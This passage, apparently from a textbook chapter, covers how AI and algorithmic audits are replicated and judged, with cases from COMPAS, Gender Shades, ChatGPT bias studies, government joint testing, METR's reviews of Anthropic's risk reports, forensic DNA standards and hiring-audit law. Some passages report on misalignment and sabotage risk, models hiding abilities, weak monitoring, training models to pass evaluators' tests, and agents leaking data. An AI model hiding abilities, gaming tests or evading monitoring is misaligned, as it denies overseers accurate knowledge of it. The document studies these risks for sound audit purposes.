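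Hardly anyone checked how ProPublica had built its COMPAS data files. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the number of defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found a mistake. ProPublica wanted to know who was arrested again within two years, so it should have left out everyone assessed after 1 April 2014, for whom it had less than two years of records. Instead, it left out only those with no new arrest and kept the rest.

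This added 998 reoffenders to the 2,253 who belonged in the file. In the table, as in ProPublica's analysis, "high" includes scores that COMPAS labels medium.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| High scorers who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Low scorers who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| Non-reoffenders who got a high score | 32.3% | 32.3% |
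| Reoffenders who got a low score | 37.4% | 37.3% |

Correcting the mistake did not change ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who got a high score, was still 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, because the mistake had added only reoffenders. The share of reoffenders who got a low score barely changed, since the extra reoffenders had almost the same mix of scores as the others.

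The corrected data did change the figures behind Northpointe's reply that a high score meant the same for both groups. The share of high scorers who reoffended fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, which widened the gap between the groups from about 4 points to 6.

Northpointe had strong reasons to look for faults in ProPublica's work, but it used the same files in its published critique and missed the mistake. Two criminal justice academics and a court official also missed it in a separate reply to ProPublica. Both groups' calculations agreed with ProPublica's on the overall rate of reoffending because all three started from the same faulty file. Another group rebuilt the data from ProPublica's original database and may have avoided the mistake, but did not point it out. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had also published the fuller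 dataset, with assessment dates, from which it had made the two-year file. If an auditor publishes only the final table, others cannot find this kind of mistake.

All of this work concerns one Florida county, so correcting the file cannot show whether COMPAS makes the same errors elsewhere. Testing that would require records from another court.

### Gender Shades: repeating an audit after the products changed

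In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The services made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit with the same portraits in August 2018, adding services from Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

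| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, original audit | Error on darker-skinned women, repeat audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Face++, IBM and Microsoft had released new versions by then, so the lower error rates don't contradict the original audit. Nobody could have re-run the original test exactly, since the old versions were no longer on sale. The high error rates for Amazon and Kairos are better evidence for the original conclusion, because they show the same problem in products that Buolamwini and Gebru had not examined. They also suggest that public criticism, rather than general progress in the industry, led the other three companies to improve, but a comparison of only five companies can't rule out other explanations.

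Reusing the portraits made the two audits comparable but did not show whether the improvements extended to other faces. The companies knew what kind of test they had failed and could have prepared for it. IBM repeated the test itself on a similar set of faces and found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The two tests used different images, and the teams may also have used different confidence thresholds for counting a prediction. Separating these causes would require running both sets of images with the same settings.

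Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is different from face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. The objection was fair, and only a test of face recognition could address it. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when they were Asian or African American as when they were white. This supports the broader conclusion that face analysis works less well for some groups, but it couldn't settle the argument about Amazon because the company had not submitted its algorithm.

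### ChatGPT's politics: which model, and in what order?

In *More human than human* (2023), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues reported that ChatGPT favoured the political left, including the Democrats in the United States. They had the model answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, first as itself and then as an average Democrat or Republican. Its own answers were much closer to those it gave as a Democrat. They repeated the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, so the result was unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

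The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor challenged the study that August in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* They pointed out that it had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. When they gave the 62 statements to ChatGPT itself, the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52. They also cited the data scientist Colin Fraser, who found that the model's apparent preference depended on which party the prompt mentioned first. When Fraser reversed the order, the model agreed mostly with the Republican.

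Neither a hundred repetitions nor a re-analysis of the saved answers could have revealed this, because every repetition used the same order of parties. Fraser needed new runs with one deliberate change, like the perturbation tests that evaluators use on benchmarks.

The criticism removed most of the study's value as evidence about ChatGPT, but it didn't show that ChatGPT was neutral. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte had already tested ChatGPT with 630 political statements for *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023) and also found a lean to the left. They had preregistered their experiments, recording their plans before collecting the answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models answer differently when they can reply freely instead of choosing from a list, and that paraphrasing the prompt can also change their answers.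 Both sides' results therefore describe a particular model answering a particular kind of question. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treats voters would do better to collect the political questions voters ask it.

OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now re-run the original test.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have begun to test models together, partly to find out why evaluators get different results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the European Union, Kenya and the United States, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network ran its first three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

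| Exercise | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, false statements about supplied texts, and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Two openly available models, on safety in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the February exercise, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages from French to Telugu, then had people and an LLM judge mark the models' answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the gap depended on the type of harm. The judge's agreement with people also varied by language. The network's report on the exercise recommends adapting translations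 to the local culture, testing the judge's instructions thoroughly, and giving human raters clearer guidelines.

Those recommendations point to likely causes, but the design could not separate them. Institutes mostly worked on their own languages, so a higher rate of unsafe answers in one language could come from the model, the translation or stricter raters. Having two institutes independently do the translation and rating for the same language would show how much of the difference came from the testers.

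In July, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan again led the work (the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the participants). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. The network's report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), focuses on problems with the testing methods rather than the models' performance. That was a sensible priority, but it makes the exercise weak evidence about any model's safety.

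Singapore and South Korea followed up one of those problems, the mishandling of sensitive data by agents in the July exercise even when nobody was attacking them. SG AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* attributes such failures to made-up information and poor understanding of context, such as who would read a message. Automated and human marks also differed, sometimes because people disagreed about the task itself. For the follow-up, SG AISI and KR AISI (2026) agreed on the main features of an agent and gave it 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started. The shared design leaves fewer possible explanations when the two institutes' results differ.

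All these exercises are closer to re-running a test than to replicating its conclusion. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the participants met beforehand to align their methods. They therefore run the same risk of shared errors as users of a shared harness. The network could learn more if, for part of each exercise, institutes tested the same conclusion in their own way and compared methods only after they had the results.

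### Checking a conclusion when the evidence is secret

Outsiders could check COMPAS and Gender Shades because they could get the data or buy the products, but much of the evidence about the most capable AI models is inside the companies that build them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Some of the support comes from the company's experience of training its models and its monitoring of how staff use them, neither of which outsiders can repeat.

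METR, which ran the study of programmers, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples left out of the public version, and did not reanalyse the underlying data or run their own tests. Their review therefore does not count as any of the three checks in the table, although an expert reading can still find weak steps in the argument.

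Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will become weaker as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

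A hypothetical example shows why doubts about detection matter. Suppose an assessment concludes "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 58% confident that the risk is low after seeing that conclusion. If the assessment missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the reader could be 95% confident.

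Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. An unused veto can still mislead readers, because if companies sometimes block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set, and readers won't know how many are missing.

METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November about the risk that AI will speed up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive internal data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed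 anything and, if so, whether its findings depended on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know that a reviewer saw the evidence, but they can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

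METR has both agreed with and criticised Anthropic's risk assessments. In March, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found some of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. This record makes METR's favourable conclusions more believable. But because METR wrote all of these reviews, readers cannot tell from them how much the judgement depends on the reviewer. Anthropic could test this by giving the same confidential file to two organisations that do not confer and letting each publish its conclusion. If they disagreed, readers would learn how uncertain the interpretation is without seeing the confidential material.

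### Why replication is rare, and what would help

Few figures exist on how many published AI evaluations other people could re-run, and the clearest is from 2023. Belz, Thomson and colleagues looked for studies to repeat in which people had rated the output of language software. They report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available, even after they contacted the authors. They prepared to repeat some of these and found flaws in all but one. Tests with automatic scoring should be easier to re-run, but the missing settings and withdrawn models described earlier suggest that many would still fail.

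Companies can remove one obstacle to replication by keeping old versions of their models available to researchers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent replication requires stable access to the same model even after a newer one replaces it. Archived outputs are the next best option, but they don't let another team try a new prompt, which is how Fraser found the problem with the ChatGPT study. For confidential records, a company can at least publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so an inspector who gets access years later can confirm that the records are the originals.

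Time is also short. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, one of them the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They contrast this with assessments that last more than 20 working days, which leave time to fix a faulty test and run it again. They also propose three levels of access:

- Evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model.
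- Evaluators also get limited access to the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, along with substantial information about it.
- Evaluators get full access to the model's internal workings, can train it further, and have comprehensive information about it.

A common scale would let two teams say whether they had the same access, which matters when their results differ. More access makes leaks more damaging. For example, word probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size. The company can reduce this risk by letting evaluators work through a controlled connection instead of giving them a copy of the model.

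Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access often depends on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Researchers without a contract may also fear losing their accounts or being sued if they test a model in ways that its terms of service forbid. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for people who do such work in good faith and follow established practices.

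Even with permission, a replication needs funding. Repeating the running example costs little, but an agent test with 500 tasks, five runs of each and a price of $2 per run would cost $5,000, not including the cost of reading transcripts. Researchers also get less credit for confirming a colleague's result than for publishing a new one, which may help explain why the mistake in the COMPAS data lasted three years. Regulators and funders could set aside part of every evaluation budget for a second team. They could then give priority to repeating results that affect important decisions, since most benchmark scores don't.

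Preregistration would make these repeats more informative. Before the second team in the running example tests the model, it should publish its scoring rules, the model version, the range of results it will count as agreement, and an encrypted copy of its requests. Otherwise, a team that gets 15% can call it either a confirmation or a contradiction. The original assessor should comment on the plan while it can still change, because an objection to the judge or the requests is more believable before anyone knows the result. Preregistration would not fix a badly designed test. Motoki and colleagues, for example, could have preregistered their prompt and still listed the two parties in the same order every time.

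## What a credible audit must contain, and why meeting a standard is not enough

Most people who rely on an audit can't wait for a second team to repeat it. They have only the report, which often states that the auditor followed a recognised standard. That statement offers little reassurance if the standard's requirements are weak, because a poor audit can meet them all.

### Five audits that could pass and still fell short

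Crime laboratories often find DNA from several people in one sample. An analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters that number into a program along with the DNA data. The program compares the probability of the data if the suspect contributed with the probability if someone else did. A jury may hear the result, so each laboratory has to test the program before using it in real cases. Since 2020, a US standard called ASB 018 has specified what those tests must include. In *US v. Anderson*, a federal court treated a program's compliance with such standards as a reason to admit its results.

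*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five public test reports from four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix. STRmix's makers say that 91 American laboratories use it and that it has featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. The researchers listed everything that the standard ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" do and read each requirement as permissively as its wording allowed. On that reading, all five tests complied, but they fell short of the standard's aims as its text and factsheet describe them.

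The most serious fault concerned the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. In one New York City test, analysts underestimated this number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the program then missed some actual contributors. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories avoided such errors by giving the program the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. According to New York's report, a trained analyst would notice certain wrong results and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested this.

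In Maryland's tests, the program wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of people who had not contributed to a sample (false positives) and missed up to 16% of those who had. The laboratory concluded that the program had performed "as expected", but had never written down what it expected. Other reports described false positives as "not unexpected" or "not a failure". The tests were mainly meant to find out which types of sample the program handles badly, so that laboratories could avoid using it on them, but none of the five reports ruled out any type.

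Jin and colleagues trace these faults to specific wording in the standard. The last column of the table lists suggested requirements that would be harder to satisfy without doing the work.

| Wording in ASB 018 | What a laboratory could do | A stricter requirement |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report error rates without saying which would be unacceptable | Set the acceptable error rates before testing |
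| "Consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Note whether the result goes up or down, without counting errors | Report error rates using analysts' own estimates |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test precision on one four-person mixture, as Maryland did | Justify the sample size by the error rate it could detect |
| Cover the range of samples "intended for analysis" | Never state the range | List the sample types the laboratory plans to analyse |
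| Determine "limitations", a term the standard leaves undefined | Advise analysts to "exhibit caution" | Name the sample types on which the laboratory won't use the program |
| "It is incumbent upon" laboratories to keep results for outsiders | Leave out the data behind a claim | Make the full results available to outside experts |

The amount of evidence considered "sufficient" varied widely. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, while New York tested 40. A program that made no mistakes on 17 mixtures could still have a true error rate as high as 16% on such mixtures, compared with 7% if it made no mistakes on 40.

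The study covers five of perhaps a hundred reports, all from laboratories that chose to publish. An official inspector might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, so they may be more critical than most. The study therefore can't establish how often laboratories test badly, or whether STRmix is inaccurate. It does show what the standard's wording permits, and anyone can check the examples against the published reports. Three of the five tests were older than the standard, so those laboratories could have claimed compliance without changing anything they did.

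### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has a different weakness. The companies it regulates largely decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants have had to tell applicants about the tool, commission a yearly independent bias audit, and publish the results, including the impact ratios described earlier.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Outsiders can't see that process,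 so they can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt, a situation the paper calls "null compliance." An earlier count by Groves et al., cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), found 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, and *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain this. Suppose 40 out of 100 employers have ratios below 0.8. If only one of them publishes its audit, but 18 of the other 60 do, then 18 of the 19 public audits will have ratios of 0.8 or higher. An employer with a low ratio has a financial reason not to publish its audit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

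New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, who called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement also depended on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

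Even an honest audit under New York City's Local Law 144 can miss discrimination. For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the score distribution. Suppose 50 out of 100 men and 50 out of 100 women score above the median. The shares are equal, so the ratio is 1.0. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, no woman gets an interview.

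The required ratios also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. The first American settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants, which these ratios would not reveal. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, or what access the auditor should have. Auditors and software makers have tried to fill some of the gaps. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks of governance and risk assessment to the required calculation. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data reliability among the problems they met when they wrote software to run the law's tests. An employer that wants a cheap audit can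 still choose an auditor who does only the minimum.

### What the EU code asks of an evaluation

The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. It applies to developers who sign it, and those who don't can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Appendix 3 of the code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires evaluations of the most capable models to have external validity, reproducibility and internal validity. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. An evaluation using the judge that passes answers with disclaimers would fail this requirement, because the model's true rate on those 200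 requests is 20%.

Construct validity isn't on the code's list. An evaluation could accurately measure how often a model refuses single requests, predict how often it refuses them in real use, give the same result every time, and still be poor evidence that the model is "safe". An auditor who follows the code has to raise this problem under one of the other headings. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) treats construct validity as part of external validity. Its example is Meta, which tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users who remove its safeguards. Anyone can download Llama 3 and retrain it cheaply, so the test was weak evidence about the risk of releasing it.

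Paskov and colleagues, most of them researchers at the think tank RAND, proposed the same three properties before the code existed, along with a fourth, portability. An evaluation is portable if other organisations can easily run it on their own computers and with other models. If the assessor in the running example wrote the tool for one company's internal servers, a regulator with complete records could reproduce the 10%, but might first need weeks to rebuild the software. The code unfortunately left out portability, even though regulators are more likely to repeat a test that takes an afternoon than one that takes weeks. Paskov and colleagues are less strict than the code about reproducibility. They accept that some evaluations can't be reproduced and ask evaluators to justify this when it happens.

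Some of the code's requirements are specific enough to check:

- Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse it would.
- Where appropriate, they must get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- They must have enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.
- The developer must not store or analyse outside evaluators' prompts and results without permission. Otherwise it could train the model to pass their tests.

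Others depend on words like "adequate", "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", which leave about as much room for interpretation as "sufficient" did in ASB 018. The code's glossary helps by listing possible evidence of internal validity, such as repeated runs, agreement between human raters and checks for leaked test data. But it also lists "large enough" samples without saying how large that is.

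Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report with five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This lets officials inspect the evidence themselves, but five samples can easily miss errors. In the running example, the judge wrongly passed 20 of the 200 answers, and a random five would include none of them about 59% of the time. With 30 answers, that chance would fall to 3%. The AI Office can request more samples, and it should do so routinely for results that a company uses to justify a release.

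### What audit reports leave out

A careful evaluation is of little use to readers if the report doesn't explain how it was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary that covers six topics: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each topic, the auditors should state their reasons, assumptions and limitations.

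The researchers checked 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025 against this list and scored each topic from 0 (not mentioned) to 2 (fully reported).

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Review of the work | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

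Only seven of the 20 reports gave details of the evaluators' access or resources. Three, all from AI developers, mentioned selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and even these mostly described people hired for comparison tests rather than the evaluators. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK institute, scored zero on this topic, although independence is the main reason to use an outside evaluator. None of the 20 reports said what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

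These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for review. The highest average score went to Google's paper on its own Gemini 1.5 model, so a well-documented report can still come from a company assessing itself.

Evaluators had little official guidance to follow. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. They found that only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two, including a draft of the EU code, called for disclosure of access and resources.

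### How much an auditor could verify

An audit deserves more trust if the auditor inspected the company's records than if the auditor accepted the company's summary of them, even when both audits describe their methods equally well. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers which kind of audit they have. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine how the company as a whole manages risk. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

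The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so for now no audit can rule out that a determined company has hidden something important, even if the company calls the audit "comprehensive".

An audit's level describes the audit rather than the company, so an AAL-2 audit might conclude that a model is dangerous and an AAL-1 audit that it is fine. A higher level also doesn't correct a bad measurement. An auditor with full access to the chat model and every company record would still report 10% if they used the judge that ignores harmful content after a disclaimer. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to protect the validity of their tests and to state conditions for each conclusion, so that it expires when they no longer hold.

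### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. New York's law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. The EU code's glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It doesn't specify how large a fee would create dependence. An evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one developer depends on that developer far more than one that gets 2%, so the audit report should state the share.

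Choosing among auditors also helps a company get a favourable report, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe and each auditor has an independent 30% chance of missing the problem. If the company hires three auditors and publishes only the most favourable report, there is a 66% chance that at least one auditor will miss the problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts to prevent this kind of shopping. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and a regulator could assign the auditor. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits, though these recommendations would restrict such organisations too.

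A product's developer sometimes does part of the audit. The quality director of Colorado's forensic laboratory wrote that ESR, which developed STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's test. Jin and colleagues point out that ASB 018 doesn't clearly forbid this, because it doesn't specify who has to meet most of its requirements. A developer can reasonably supply software and explain how it works, but someone else should choose the test cases and interpret the results.

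Whoever sets the scope can decide much of the result in advance. If the chat model's developer limits the audit to single messages in English, even an independent auditor will learn nothing about long conversations or other languages. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope when problems appear. If a company refuses, the auditor can at least list what they asked to see and couldn't.

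Control over publication matters as much. Under the EU code, developers should give some independent evaluators free access to models after release and should not retaliate against those who test in good faith. The evaluators may publish within 30 business days, unless publication would seriously increase a risk. An audit before release usually rests on a private contract, which may give the company more power. Anthropic, for example, kept the right to veto METR's review. Companies need a chance to correct factual errors and remove dangerous details, but they could have that without a veto if the auditor announced the audit at the start, because readers would then notice if no report appeared.

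### Where reasonable people disagree

Auditors often object to detailed rules because AI changes quickly. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back better methods, and they propose an expert group in the EU to keep the standards up to date. A 2024 rule requiring a particular benchmark might now require one that every leading model has memorised. But ASB 018 gave laboratories wide discretion, and they used it to avoid stating what would count as failure.

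The best compromise is for a standard to fix the steps and leave the numbers to experts. Jin and colleagues want each laboratory to state which mixtures it will analyse, so that others can check whether it tested them, but they don't want a standard to force every laboratory to test five-person mixtures. Similarly, a standard for chat models could require assessors to publish their limit before the test and show that their sample is large enough to detect a breach, without specifying 200 requests or a maximum rate of 10%. Such a rule would still apply after many changes in technology. An assessor could still set an absurdly high limit, but readers would see it.

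Openness conflicts with security when a report would reveal how to make a weapon or get around a safeguard, and with protecting trade secrets when it would reveal how a company trains its models. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. It is sensible to withhold dangerous prompts and technical details from the public, but the shorter version should still include who paid for the audit, how many days it lasted, and what kind of access the auditors had. Reports omit these facts most often, even though they would be of little help to terrorists or competitors.

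Cost is a stronger objection when the developer is small. A $300,000 audit would take 30% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.003% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Staufer and colleagues admit that fuller reporting alone would burden small organisations and urgent evaluations. The EU code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations. These concessions are reasonable, but the amount of testing should depend mainly on what a model can do, since a company with 20 employees could release a dangerous model.

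The code already exempts a developer from external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the process. Part of the evidence is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on simple benchmarks. But on a 100-question test, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so a tie between two models is weak evidence that they are alike. The code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for measurement error, and officials should check that developers apply one.

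People also disagree about whether to accredit AI auditors now. Brundage and colleagues support an accreditation programme with several levels, overseen by a body like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. Without accreditation, buyers have little except reputation to judge auditors by. However, nobody yet knows which methods reliably find hidden faults in AI models, and accreditation could give weak methods an authority they haven't earned, much as ASB 018 did for tests that laboratories were already running.

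An accreditor could start with matters that don't depend on unsettled science, such as conflicts of interest, security and record-keeping. To assess skill, it could give every applicant the same set of models, some with planted faults and some without, and publish how many of each kind the applicant classified correctly. Success in finding planted faults only roughly predicts success in finding natural ones, but it is better evidence of competence than a certificate for following a procedure. Accreditation should expire after a year or so, because the models will have changed.

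### Judging a finished report

The following table lists the main properties to look for in a credible audit. If one is missing, the audit's conclusion may still be correct, but the reader will have to take that part on trust.

| Property | Evidence that would show it | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | A definition of the property, and reasons why the test measures it | A narrow test supports a broad word such as "safe" |
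| Internal validity | Human checks of the scorer, known-answer tests, error bars | One rate, with no information about who or what marked the answers |
| External validity | A comparison of test conditions with real use | Single-message results presented as a forecast for all users |
| Reproducibility | Model version, prompts, settings, code and saved answers | "We used standard methods" |
| Portability | Another organisation has run the test on its own system | The test works only on the developer's servers |
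| A possible failure | A pass mark, published before the test | Bad results described as "expected" |
| Limits on use | A list of uses that the results don't support | Advice to "exercise caution" |
| Adequate access | Days spent, model versions seen, requests refused | "Full cooperation", with no details |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the auditor, and the auditor's other ties to the company | No statement about money |
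| Freedom to publish | The contract's terms on vetoes and redactions | No word on who approved the text |
| An expiry date | Changes that would require a new audit | An old report cited for an updated model |

Suppose the report on the chat model says only that an independent assessor followed a recognised standard and measured a 10% rate of harmful answers. It fails nearly every row. To repair it, the assessor first publishes the company's limit of 12%, before doing any more work. Two trained raters then mark all 200 saved answers without seeing the judge's marks. They find 40 harmful answers, and the assessor reports a rate of 20%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 26% for similar requests.

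The new report states that the company paid for the audit and chose the assessor, who had 15 business days and no access to a version without safeguards. It limits the finding to single messages in English, states that any change to the model or its safeguards requires a new test, and makes no claim about the model's general safety. The company can argue that its 12% limit was too strict, but it published that limit beforehand, so it can't describe 20% as expected.
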